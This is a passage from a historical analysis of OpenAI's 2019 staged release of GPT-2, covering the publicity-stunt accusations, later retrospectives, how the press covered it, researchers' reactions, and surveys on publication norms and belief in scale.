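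On 15 February, the day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had responded mostly negatively. He reported their claim that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to generate media hype. The accusation persisted into August, when MIT Technology Review (2019) wrote that some researchers considered the decision a smart precaution while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. OpenAI's change in 2019 from a non-profit into a company that could take investment suggested a financial motive, and Shevlane notes that many onlookers assumed it wanted to attract investors.

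People who call the warning a stunt may mean that OpenAI wanted attention for a debate about publishing, for itself, or for the idea of very large models, and these accusations need different evidence.

OpenAI wanted attention for publication norms, and its staff were open about this. When OpenAI announced the model, Clark said that withholding it would not save the world from bad actors but that someone had to start the conversation, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. OpenAI also did a good deal of work on the subject afterwards. In early March, it and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and campaigning groups, held a dinner at which researchers and managers discussed whether laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. The guests did not agree, but Shevlane heard that one manager from a large company left wanting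 to re-examine its review process. By the end of June, OpenAI and the Partnership had begun a joint project on questions that scientists might ask themselves before publication. In August, OpenAI published the legal agreement under which it shared its larger models, so that other groups could copy the arrangement.

OpenAI used staged release again for CLIP, a 2021 program that matches pictures with captions. Robin said the reasons were basically the same as for GPT-2, and mentioned that the gradual release had taught OpenAI about uses it had not foreseen. Since OpenAI repeated the practice two years later, it was probably more than a way to launch one model.

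Cameron openly acknowledged that the publicity was useful. Ten years earlier, Cameron said, a company could present a new AI system as purely good news, but OpenAI had complained about the dangers so loudly and for so long that other companies now had to consider how a careless release would look. The staff who wanted new norms therefore had good reason to welcome headlines, and the critics were right that OpenAI meant the decision to be noticed.

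The claim that OpenAI wanted attention for itself is harder to test. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, but The Next Web calls this a fairly normal approach. The February text ended with a notice that OpenAI was hiring, addressed to readers excited about language models. OpenAI was about to seek investors, so it probably cared about fame, and it wanted to speak before Google did partly because it wanted influence.

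Calling the warning a stunt is a stronger claim, however, because it implies that the staff did not believe what they said about misuse, or would have released the model if there had been no publicity to gain. According to the interviews, people were worrying in private months before the announcement, which contradicts the idea that they were pretending. Staff also continued to take the matter seriously when it brought no publicity. In June 2019 the student Connor Leahy wrote that he had rebuilt GPT-2 and planned to publish his version. By the next day Clark and two of the GPT-2 paper's authors were on a call with him, explaining in more detail than the announcement had how propagandists might use such a model.

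Cameron also said that the staff had expected the decision to "suck for everyone" and were not naive about the reaction. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it may seem, because a company might accept researchers' scorn if the decision made it famous with everyone else.

The interviews cannot settle whether OpenAI would have released the model if withholding it had brought no publicity. Cameron and Robin had good reason to give a respectable answer, and people can believe in a danger while enjoying the attention they get for announcing it. The record contains a motive for self-promotion and some ordinary signs of it, but no direct evidence that it was the deciding reason.

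MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI consistently answered the charge by saying that withholding the model was an important experiment in how to handle high-stakes research. This reply is compatible with the interviews, although it omits the fear of being overtaken by Google. Later findings also gave some support to the original worry. In August OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers had judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. OpenAI did not have this result in February, so it cannot have been a reason for the decision.

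Almost no evidence supports the claim that OpenAI issued the warning to advertise scale. OpenAI discussed scale in the parts of the announcement that described the model and its scores. The section on release covered deception, abuse and the duties of researchers. Cameron spoke of rapid progress but did not attribute it to size in the remarks about the decision that Shevlane quotes. Staff who hoped to delay copies of the model had a reason not to reveal how simple the method was. They published it anyway because the paper followed the usual norms of science, even though the release of the weights did not.

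Intentionally or not, the warning still associated size with danger. OpenAI named "large language models" as the source of the threat, and in August it added that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". If the warning did spread belief in scale, the policy team seems to have done so while arguing about something else.

### How the participants looked back

In 2024 Clark, by then at Anthropic, published an essay about the decision. In a passage Willison quotes, Clark borrowed the finance saying that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent. He argued that someone may be right about what will happen but is still unlikely to be right about when. Applied to GPT-2, this would mean that OpenAI foresaw real dangers but announced them too early.

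Clark concluded that it is better to argue for a few policies that would be sensible in any future than to bet on policies designed for one, especially when the bet depends on a confident view of distant risks. Clark had also become more wary of proposals based on risk, because they tend to give power to a regulator and governments rarely give power back. These are the regrets of someone who took the danger seriously in 2019. Clark had no need to protect OpenAI's reputation by then, but was reviewing a judgment that was partly Clark's own. The essay appeared around the end of the five years that Cameron had given the AI community to prepare.

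OpenAI gave a different account in March 2025, in a document on its approach to safety. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI now saw progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, as continuous. It wrote that people who expected a sudden leap would learn about safety by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, seeing how people use them, and improving the safeguards over time.

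Brundage, who had left OpenAI, objected strongly. He said the company had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so the episode was an early example of iterative deployment. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution, and that "none of it" had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He suspected OpenAI was rewriting the story to make concern look alarmist, so that anyone who wanted to delay a future release would need overwhelming evidence of immediate danger.

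The record from 2019 and 2020 mostly supports Brundage about the motive. The announcement is about misuse by people and does not mention human-level machines arriving suddenly. Cameron expected progress to continue and speed up, which is a reason to start early with or without a sudden leap. However, OpenAI's description of its caution as outsized is more accurate than Brundage allowed. Cameron knew that many people would find the caution laughable but thought it worthwhile because of later models.

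Brundage also made the plan sound more orderly than it was. In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and Shevlane notes that the policy had at first looked like a partial release with no further releases to follow.

OpenAI and Brundage both had a stake in the history, since OpenAI was defending a policy of releasing models readily and Brundage's own work was under attack. Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the company from outside in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that when a technology improves exponentially, anyone who refuses to act "too early", judging by the effects visible so far, will act too late. On that view, a careful laboratory should have expected to look silly over GPT-2 and accepted it.

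## Press coverage: what reporters told the public

OpenAI's policy staff wanted the public to think of machine-written text as a risk, and most people could learn about GPT-2 only from journalists. The press could spread belief in scale only if journalists reported that GPT-2's ability came from its size.

### The advance briefing

Before it published anything, OpenAI emailed details of GPT-2 to selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. A wave of stories followed on 14 February, according to The Next Web. Its reporter objected that about half of the email concerned GPT-2 and half the ethics of releasing AI models in general. The reporter thought these were separate stories and that OpenAI should not have sent them out as one. Few journalists who received both would have led with GPT-2's benchmark scores.

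OpenAI also gave several publications temporary access to GPT-2, according to The Verge's *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* (Vincent, 2019). When The Verge typed in an antisemitic opening, GPT-2 produced more antisemitic text and cited an invented book by Joseph Goebbels. MIT Technology Review's reporter also tried it and wrote in *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) that it often produced "superficially coherent gibberish" but was remarkably good at other times. The Guardian gave it the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and got back dystopian science fiction, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator*. The Guardian columnist Hannah Jane Parkinson had it continue one of her own articles. Fox News quoted the resulting headline, "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse,"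 in a story reprinted from the Australian site news.com.au.

These reporters were among the very few outsiders who had used the full model, so they did not have to rely on samples OpenAI had chosen. EFF, the digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had given journalists access before other experts, and many researchers agreed. But the reporters could not learn much from their trials about the effect of the model's size. Neither Vincent nor MIT Technology Review described giving the same prompt to the small model, which would have shown what the extra parameters did.

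OpenAI's staff did raise scale in at least one interview. David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, told Vincent that the next step would simply be to feed GPT-2 more data, and that the company was interested, and "maybe a little scared", to see what would happen. Vincent ended the article with that remark, so readers who finished it encountered something close to belief in scale, along with a hint of danger.

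### Twelve reports

Twelve English-language reports from the weeks after the announcement give some idea of how reporters used this material. They are not a random sample and exclude the Guardian, Wired and the BBC, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

The twelve articles are also less independent than their number suggests. Five cite the Guardian: those from Gizmodo and Fox News, TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*, McCall's (2019) *This AI Tool Is So Terrifying, Its Creators Don't Want To Release* on the popular science site IFLScience, and The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?*, which is a digest of other outlets' articles. CBS News' *Creators Of Writing AI Say It Could Do Damage In Wrong Hands* was a wire story from CNN. Kahn (2019) wrote *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* for Bloomberg and Fortune. Cockburn's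 (2019) *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, in the Independent, relied mostly on OpenAI's announcement. *The AI That Writes Fake News* (2019), in the data industry trade site Datanami, borrowed quotations from The Verge and MIT Technology Review.

| Report | Is the headline about danger? | Size or data given | Does it credit size for the improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent (The Verge) | Partly | 8 million links, 40GB | No, but more data is the next step |
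| MIT Technology Review | Yes | 45 million pages | Partly (amount of text) |
| Cockburn (Independent) | Yes | 8 million pages | No |
| Datanami | Yes | 8 million pages, 40GB | No, credits the Transformer design |
| Kahn (Bloomberg, Fortune) | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Gizmodo | Yes | 8 million pages, 40GB, ten times the first GPT's data | No |
| TechRadar | Yes | About 10 million articles | Yes (amount of data) |
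| CBS News (CNN) | Yes | 8 million pages | No |
| McCall (IFLScience) | Yes | 8 million pages | No |
| Fox News | Yes | 8 million pages | No |
| The Week | Yes | "Millions" of stories and articles | No |
| The Next Web | Mocks the alarm | "Millions" of Reddit posts, a "bigger model" | Yes (model size and computers) |

Ten of the twelve headlines presented GPT-2 as a danger or a source of fake news. Only two reporters plainly credited the improvement to size. MIT Technology Review came close when it wrote that recent progress had come from feeding general-purpose programs "very large amounts of text" and that OpenAI had taken this to a new level.

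None of the twelve reports gave the number of parameters, although OpenAI stated it, 1.5 billion, near the top of its announcement. Outside the twelve, the Australian consumer site GadgetGuy printed the number in *OpenAI has a new coherent text generator called GPT-2*, but called them "language parameters". Nine of the twelve gave a figure for the training data. Reporters probably found data easier to explain, since most readers know what a web page is, while a parameter needs a longer explanation.

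Some reporters attributed GPT-2's improvement to the amount of training data. TechRadar wrote that the "sheer volume of data" had given the system a much better understanding of language. The American Genius, a small business news site, credited the better writing to a dataset "15 times bigger and broader" than the previous one, a figure it attributed to Dario Amodei. However, OpenAI had trained all four sizes of GPT-2 on the same web pages, so it had provided less evidence for the effect of more data than for the effect of a larger model.

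Reported figures for the size of the dataset ranged from eight million pages to 45 million. Readers could not tell whether any of these was a lot without knowing how much data earlier programs had used. Gizmodo and TechRadar made that comparison with earlier programs. Vincent, in The Verge, instead described the dataset as "relatively compact", at "just 40GB". Someone who relied on that article might reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had done well with rather little data.

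Of the twelve reports, only The Next Web's explained that the model itself was larger. Its reporter wrote that text generators were "old hat" and that the new accomplishment was having the resources to train a bigger one than anybody else. This was accurate, and the article used it as a reason not to be impressed. It suggested a headline saying that OpenAI had improved a text generator. The reporter accepted that size explained the improvement but did not predict what a still larger model would do.

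### Alarm without an explanation

The argument that the warning spread belief in scale depends on coverage that featured both the withholding and the model's size. Eight of the twelve reports put the decision not to release the model in the headline or near the top. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* treated the secrecy as new, noting that no major research group was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons. But very few reporters explained that GPT-2 was a larger version of an existing design. CNN wrote that GPT-2 built on an earlier system, but did not say it was a larger version of that system.

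These reports spread alarm about fake text but did little to spread belief in scale. Cockburn, Gizmodo, Datanami and CNN all reported that the public version was smaller, and CNN added that it was "essentially a less capable version" of the same program. Some attentive readers may have inferred that size and ability went together, but the reports mentioned size only in passing. MIT Technology Review called the public version "simplified" and did not tell its readers that it was smaller.

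Reporters did convey an expectation of progress. Jack Clark told MIT Technology Review that propagandists could use the technology if it matured, which might take one or two years. The Week quoted Clark as "not sounding the alarm" yet, though this might change after two or three more years of progress. Readers could expect much better text generators soon without knowing why they would improve. For an election official worried about propaganda, say, this expectation would have nearly the same practical effects as belief in scale. It would be much less useful to an investor deciding what to pay for, who needs to know that the progress comes from larger models.

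Several reporters also made GPT-2 sound more capable than OpenAI had. Gizmodo reported that the model handled translation and summarisation at a level comparable to specialised systems, and TechRadar, citing the Guardian, reported that it often outperformed them. In its announcement, OpenAI called the model's scores on these tasks "far from state-of-the-art". The two reports therefore made the model seem more impressive than its results justified, but they still gave readers no reason to connect its ability with its number of parameters.

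The press could have spread belief in scale indirectly. A student or an engineer who learned of GPT-2 from an alarming headline might have gone on to read OpenAI's announcement or the technical paper, which contained the evidence about size. An article could have had this effect without discussing size itself. The contents of the twelve reports cannot show how many people did this, but a few hundred of the right people would have mattered more than a million who read only the headline.

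### The samples in print

Nine of the twelve reports also printed passages written by GPT-2. Four printed the unicorn story, and three printed a news report about the theft of a train carriage of nuclear material in Cincinnati, which included a statement from an energy secretary who did not exist. Kahn's article consists largely of the Cincinnati story and mentions OpenAI's decision only in its last paragraph.

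Vincent and MIT Technology Review, who had both used the program, also began with what it could write and came to the withholding later. Most of the reporters who worked from other people's accounts began with the withholding. The sample is small, but this pattern suggests that the technology reporters who tried GPT-2 found its prose interesting enough to build a story around. The warning seems to have mattered more as the story passed to general news sites. OpenAI had invited the reporters who tried GPT-2, so their interest doesn't reliably show what would have happened if it had published the model quietly.

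Nobody printed passages by the small and large models side by side, so press coverage showed a wide audience how well GPT-2 could write but not how much of this was due to its size.

Some of the attention went to Elon Musk, who had helped to found and fund OpenAI. Eight of the twelve reports name him, and fewer give the reason the model had improved. Gizmodo put his name at the front of its headline, while The Next Web pointed out that he was no longer involved.

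### How much attention

The evidence of how many people the coverage reached is informal. The Next Web complained that dozens of outlets had reported that the system was too dangerous. In August, MIT Technology Review wrote that GPT-2 had "catapulted" OpenAI into the public eye. Howard said on 15 February that every layperson he had spoken to about the model had reacted with "stunned amazement", though people who talk to an AI researcher about language models are not typical of the public. On MetaFilter, the thread about OpenAI's announcement drew 41 comments, and 33 users marked it as a favourite.

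This evidence consists of impressions and one forum's tallies, with no count of articles or searches. Even an exact count would not distinguish between the two explanations, because a person who searched for GPT-2 in February 2019 might have wanted to learn about the danger, read more samples or find out what Musk was doing. At most, the evidence shows that a technical result had reached people who did not normally follow the field.

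### Fresh occasions

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each with a larger model, so the press could return to it several times. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (August 2019) kept the alarming tone in its headline but also reported that the February model had been 8 per cent of the size of the full one, the next roughly a quarter, and the latest half. In February the same magazine had not mentioned the model's size. Reporters could not describe a staged release without mentioning size, so the policy did more than the original warning to put model size into the news.

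The August release changed the mind of a reporter at The Next Web who had mocked the February coverage. After trying the 774-million-parameter model on Adam King's website, the reporter wrote of being "legitimately terrified" about what people might do with it. The reporter conceded that the program still produced garbage most of the time, but said a few clicks usually led to something convincing. The reporter also noted that OpenAI had not reinvented AI but had simply built a powerful model with existing techniques, then asked what such a model would be capable of "at double that, or triple".

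That question is the forecasting half of belief in scale, or at least its beginning. The reporter had known since February that GPT-2 was a bigger version of an old idea, and had read the warning and dismissed it. By August, the reporter could use a larger model, and the change in view is consistent with having been persuaded by using it. But this is one journalist's account, and the new article was mainly about the danger. The reporter also said OpenAI had been right to delay the release, so the demonstration made the warning more believable too.

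When OpenAI released the full model in November, The Next Web reported that it had 1.5 billion parameters and introduced readers to the idea that a higher number matters. Public access had made the model more familiar and OpenAI's warning less frightening, and other reporters treated the program as a toy. Gizmodo's *Turns Out Elon Musk-Backed OpenAI's Text Generator Is More Funny Than Dangerous* described it as hard to stop playing with, although the staff also used it to produce an eerily good fake letter about internet regulation. Digital Trends' *Get ready to waste your day with this creepily accurate text-generating A.I*, also from 2019, likewise presented the program as appealing because anyone could try it.

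### "Too dangerous to release"

In its announcement, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and said it was unsure of its decision. People remember the company calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but the announcement does not contain that phrase or the word "dangerous". According to The Next Web, OpenAI later explained that it had not meant to give journalists the impression that it knew the model was dangerous. It said it had not been certain the model was safe, and that it was worried about text generators in general.

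Headlines soon dropped the doubt. The Next Web describes the stories of 14 February as being about an AI "so dangerous it couldn't be released". The next day, the Independent attributed the phrase "too dangerous to release" to the model's creators in its headline. Gizmodo wrote that the company "claims" this, and TechRadar wrote that the system was "deemed" too dangerous, without saying in the headline who had deemed it so. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called such a headline "overwrought" and contrasted it with what OpenAI had written.

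Still, the headlines had a basis in OpenAI's decision. OpenAI withheld the program because people might misuse it, which means it judged the release too risky, at least for the time being. The headlines made this provisional judgment sound firm and attributed the danger to this particular program rather than to what people might do with such programs. Their paraphrase was easier to remember than the original, but it dropped the word "large" from OpenAI's "large language models", so it didn't mention scale.

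Later writers often attributed the phrase "too dangerous" to OpenAI itself. Digital Trends wrote that OpenAI had said the algorithm was too dangerous for the general public. An essay from Arrowsmith Press put "too dangerous to make public" in quotation marks, as something OpenAI had told the technology press. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's new text generator writes sad poems and corrects lousy grammar* (2020), an article on GPT-2's successor, that the lab had "initially said" the risk of disinformation made GPT-2 too dangerous to share, and that the decision to withhold it had generated "a lot of helpful hype". Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, did not use the phrase in the remarks that Vincent quoted in The Verge. He said that GPT-2 wrote an essay as good as its best one only "a small fraction of the time" and that it translated far less well than specialised systems.

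Researchers began joking about the phrase "too dangerous" almost at once. A follow-up article from The Verge, which The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted, described people announcing, as a joke, that they had made an amazing breakthrough in the lab but that the results were too dangerous to share. People were still mocking the claim in 2026. On 8 April, surprisetalk (2026) posted a seven-year-old Slate article to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. One commenter asked for a compilation of "classic OpenAI moments", with GPT-2 first on the list. The commenter complained that AI companies had been overhyping their models for years, but also used and loved Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

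## Statements and surveys: how researchers reacted

The researchers who joked about GPT-2 being too dangerous to release knew that it was an existing design made larger, which most newspaper readers did not. Many gave this as their reason for not being impressed. They accepted one part of the belief in scale, that size had produced the improvement, but said little about what the next increase in size would bring.

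### "Interesting but not surprising"

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the GPT-2 results "interesting but not surprising" in a blog post written within days of the announcement and reproduced by Zeus News. He placed GPT-2 in a run of similar work. In 2018 the Allen Institute for AI had released ELMo, a system built from very large language models, and Google had followed with BERT. That December a Google team had trained a Transformer on piano music, and Lipton, who has a background in music, was surprised by how long the pieces stayed coherent. GPT-2 did something comparable with prose. He thought that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might have produced the same results within a month or two.

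Lipton called the model impressive and noted that it often beat earlier approaches. He also agreed that programs of this kind posed some risk, having trained one himself in 2015 that could fake product reviews in the style of a particular reviewer. But he complained that OpenAI behaved as if its technology differed from everyone else's. By his account, training large language models and applying them to other tasks had already become an all-consuming pursuit in the field. If so, many specialists had assumed that large models were worth building before OpenAI issued its warning, and they would have learned little from it on that point.

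Another researcher, whom Shevlane quotes without naming, tweeted sarcastically that GPT-2 was now dangerous because its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 0.8 lower than the previous record. The figure is right, but it compares GPT-2 with the best earlier system. Researchers usually judge a new paper by how far it beats the record, and by that standard GPT-2 was a small advance. The evidence about size came from comparing OpenAI's own models, whose perplexity on the same test more than halved as size increased.

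Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford University, also wanted a different kind of comparison in his February open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He described GPT-2 as a scaled-up GPT and doubted that it was better than public models such as BERT. Google had tested BERT's design, which reads text in both directions, against a one-directional design like GPT's, and had shown an advantage that did not depend on size. OpenAI had published no such comparison for GPT-2. Asking for one is reasonable if the aim is to test a new idea, because holding size constant rules it out as the reason for a better result, but doing so also removes the effect that would support belief in scale.

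Hugh Zhang, who criticized the decision to withhold the model, was more generous about its writing. He pointed out that the unicorns seem to have one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and that an absurd prompt helps to hide absurd sentences, but he considered GPT-2's text "a cut above" that of any other model he had seen. He at first judged the unselected samples from the wrong page. After Radford told him, he read the right ones and added a correction saying that they were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories".

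### Howard's answer

Howard agreed with the language researchers that GPT-2 involved no real algorithmic leap, but he thought they had missed the point. In his view, the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved at all, and OpenAI had demonstrated something different in kind from earlier work, even without a theoretical breakthrough.

Howard had helped develop some of the methods behind such models and had been warning about their misuse for some time. By his account, the wider community noticed some of these concerns only when OpenAI showed what the technology could do. This is about the closest the record comes to a warning without a striking model, and it went largely unheard. The case supports the explanation that credits the model, but only weakly, because Howard lacked OpenAI's access to the press and the concerns he mentions were about misuse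 rather than scale.

His post also shows how the warning drew a specialist's attention to size. OpenAI had written that people might use large models to generate abusive language "at scale", apparently meaning in large quantities, and that it was therefore releasing a much smaller version. Howard took this to mean that the scale of the model was the issue, and he worked out what it would cost. The first GPT had occupied eight graphics processors for a month. He estimated that a model ten times larger would need about 80, at roughly 50,000 dollars in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A patient group could instead buy eight processors and finish in ten months for about 20,000 dollars.

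Howard concluded that a foreign power could easily afford GPT-2 and that small organisations could not. He therefore treated size mainly as a question of who could pay for such a model, and did not ask what a model ten times larger again could do.

### Reporters before researchers

OpenAI had let several journalists use the full model before the announcement, and researchers resented it. In a tweet of 19 February, reprinted by The Next Web, Matt Gardner of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers that he knew of had, and that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". At least one university researcher, Sam Bowman, had commented on a draft of the announcement, but that did not necessarily give him access to the model.

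EFF linked the early access to headlines about a robot apocalypse and to misinformation spreading at the time about what language models could do. It also objected to the decision itself, arguing that a respected laboratory endangers the custom of open publication when it decides on its own to abandon full release. ACM SIGAI, the artificial intelligence group of a large association of computer scientists, passed on this argument.

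Part of this was wounded pride, but the order of access also affected what researchers had reason to believe. A doctoral student at Berkeley, whom Shevlane calls "Alexis", described being sceptical of other people's advances unless it was possible to probe, test and build on them. Alexis always wondered whether a result deserved attention. OpenAI gave such researchers a paper, some samples and the smallest of the four models, so anyone who tried GPT-2 in February 2019 would have used its least persuasive version. That effect came from withholding the larger models' weights, not from the warning.

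Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, raised a more practical objection. She told VentureBeat that the policy hurt students and academics with the least access to computers and did little to stop malicious groups, who could reproduce the work from the paper and the blog post. Her argument depends on the large model being worth having, since students would otherwise have lost very little. A researcher could therefore oppose what OpenAI did in February and still think that size mattered.

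### Risk and credit

Shevlane's interviews help explain why specialists disliked the warning itself, apart from the decision to withhold the full model. AI advances in small steps across many papers, and researchers build their careers on credit for their own steps. University researchers already felt that company laboratories marketed their papers too well and got more than their fair share of citations. To them, the warning that GPT-2 was unusually risky sounded like a claim to a breakthrough. They compared the model with earlier work, as they would for any such claim, and found that it was a larger version of GPT.

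The warning could have lowered belief in scale among the people best able to assess the evidence for it. Specialists who came across GPT-2 as an ordinary technical paper might have looked at the charts of performance against size and wondered how far the trend would continue. Those who came across it as a worldwide news story were more likely to ask whether OpenAI deserved the attention. They had good grounds to answer that it didn't, because the model was "only bigger", and so to dismiss GPT-2 for the same fact that should have made it interesting.

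How often this happened is uncertain. None of these critics said they had given up an earlier belief in scale. Lipton called the work ordinary because he knew the literature. He would probably have thought the same if OpenAI had published GPT-2 quietly, though he might not have written about it. Some of the mockery did not concern the model's merits. On 19 February Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human being could also spread fake news and conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

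The warning took up much of the time specialists might have spent on the results. Hugh Zhang's letter was mostly about publication. So was The Gradient's reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended OpenAI by arguing that laboratories have to consider the misuse of what they release. *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019), a live panel organised by the machine-learning podcast TWIML, grew out of the same argument, after reactions that ranged from confusion to frustration. Someone could follow all of this closely without hearing anyone discuss whether a model ten times the size would be much better.

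A comment under Lipton's post gives an idea of how the hype and its correction affected someone at the edge of the field. The director of a health communication centre at Northwestern University, who had published a couple of papers on machine learning in the 1980s, admitted to having fallen for the hype "to a certain extent" and thanked Lipton for a dose of reality. But the director had not known that programs could now write such long and coherent passages, and suggested that Lipton might be too close to the work to see how remarkable it was.

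### Writers who looked further ahead

The people who drew larger conclusions from GPT-2 in early 2019 were often not language researchers. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, had many readers among programmers, discussed it in several essays that February. *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* reprinted two of the model's texts, a homework essay on the causes of the American Civil War and a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*. Alexander admired how much the model had learned about genre and setting, and credited this to the size of its training data. But the details were inconsistent. Characters appeared and vanished, and the story had sometimes one Ring and sometimes two.

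Alexander thought the result read like a dream. He suggested that the brain is also a machine for predicting what comes next, and that a sleeping brain may do this at a small fraction of its capacity, so weak prediction might explain the incoherence of both dreams and GPT-2's text. He returned to the idea a few days later in an essay recorded by the SSC Podcast (2019), after a machine-learning researcher wrote to him that GPT-2 was a brute-force pattern matcher that turned the internet into a "slightly unappetizing slurry". Alexander replied that people blend their experience too, only more finely. He thought GPT-2 was worse at it because it was less powerful than a brain, not because it was "doing a different thing".

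Alexander's view that the difference is one of power comes close to belief in scale, because bigger models might close that difference. He based this view on GPT-2's samples. He referred to one section of the technical paper, on the LAMBADA test, but did not compare the four model sizes. His essay on dreams does not mention the warning, but he may still have first heard of GPT-2 because of it, since he wrote about the model in the week after the headlines.

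Others drew different conclusions from the samples. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin (2019) went through the unicorn story line by line, asking why anyone would name animals after Ovid because of their horn, and how unicorns could descend from a human and a unicorn. Her subject was the inattention that lets readers miss such inconsistencies. *Implications of GPT-2*, a post on a forum for people concerned about AI risk, did look ahead. Its author started from being "impressed by GPT-2" and would not have been surprised if a future version could take over the work of AI safety researchers, although a commenter doubted that GPT-2 was much of a step in that direction.

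Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who became one of the best-known advocates of scale outside the laboratories, spent part of 2019 training released versions of GPT-2 to write poetry. Branwen's long essay in favour of scale appeared in 2020, after GPT-3, so it can't show what effect GPT-2 alone would have had.

The most direct argument against scale came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), he treated GPT-2 as a very expensive test of an old philosophical claim, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience with almost nothing built in. He praised the fluency of its text but gave it small problems on a public website, some of which it got wrong. GPT-2 gave a total of five trophies when one was added to two others on a table, and 24 cookies for four plates with one cookie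 each. On his own short benchmark, it was right about 20.6 per cent of the time.

Marcus concluded that the experiment was monumental but that "so far it has failed", and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. He quoted the opposite view from Sutskever, who had told *The New Yorker* in October 2019 that with enough data and computing power GPT-2 "will do amazing things". They disagreed partly because Marcus was measuring how well the current model reasoned, while Sutskever was talking about what more resources would achieve. Marcus's article did not compare models of different sizes, so his results did not show whether reasoning improved with size. Later models easily answer the kind of questions he asked, although their developers changed more than the size.

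The five fullest of these texts can be set side by side.

| Writer | Judged GPT-2 by | Place of the warning | View of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | The public's reaction, the cost of training | Main subject | Gave a result different in kind, at a price many can pay |
| Lipton | Scores and samples | Main subject | Normal progress on a path everyone was following |
| Hugh Zhang | Samples | Main subject | Impressive text, but no proof of an advantage over BERT |
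| Alexander | Samples, one test in the paper | Absent | Weaker than a brain but similar in kind |
| Marcus | Trials of a released version | Mentioned once | Tried, and so far not enough |

Alexander and Marcus gave the most thought to what a system like GPT-2 could become and wrote the least about the warning. They reached opposite conclusions after reading similar samples of its prose. Five articles are far too few to represent the field, but they suggest that people who formed a view about scale in this period did so by reading the model's output.

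### The survey of 2019

People who post about a controversy tend to have strong feelings about it, so surveys are a useful check. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran a survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full model. They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least some of the questions.

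The researchers named GPT-2 as a prime example of the recent controversy over publishing, but they asked about publication in general. Of those who answered, 59 per cent agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of a piece of work before publishing it. When asked how openly researchers should share each part of their work, 84 per cent said that researchers must always share a general description of the methods, as OpenAI had done for GPT-2. Only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model, which OpenAI had held back, and this was the lowest figure for any part.

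Most respondents still wanted to encourage people to share models, so this was not an endorsement of OpenAI's policy. It does suggest that the angriest critics in February did not represent machine learning researchers as a whole. Alternatively, opinion may have softened over eight months of argument, but Zhang and colleagues had no earlier answers to these questions for comparison. They also found that OpenAI was among the more trusted technology companies, along with DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, so the warning had not ruined its reputation among specialists. The published results do not measure whether respondents expected larger models to keep improving.

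### The survey of 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) did ask about scale. It surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. This was the group Howard had described as unimpressed. The survey ran in May and June 2022, and the team analysed answers from 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of those who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

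Only 17 per cent of respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with whatever computing power and data might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in language processing. On average, respondents guessed that 47 per cent would agree, the largest gap between prediction and result that Michael and colleagues found in the survey. Respondents also expected their colleagues to name more hardware and data as the most likely source of influential advances over the next ten years, but the most popular answer was better formulation of problems and tasks. About 72 per cent thought the field concentrated too much on scaling up.

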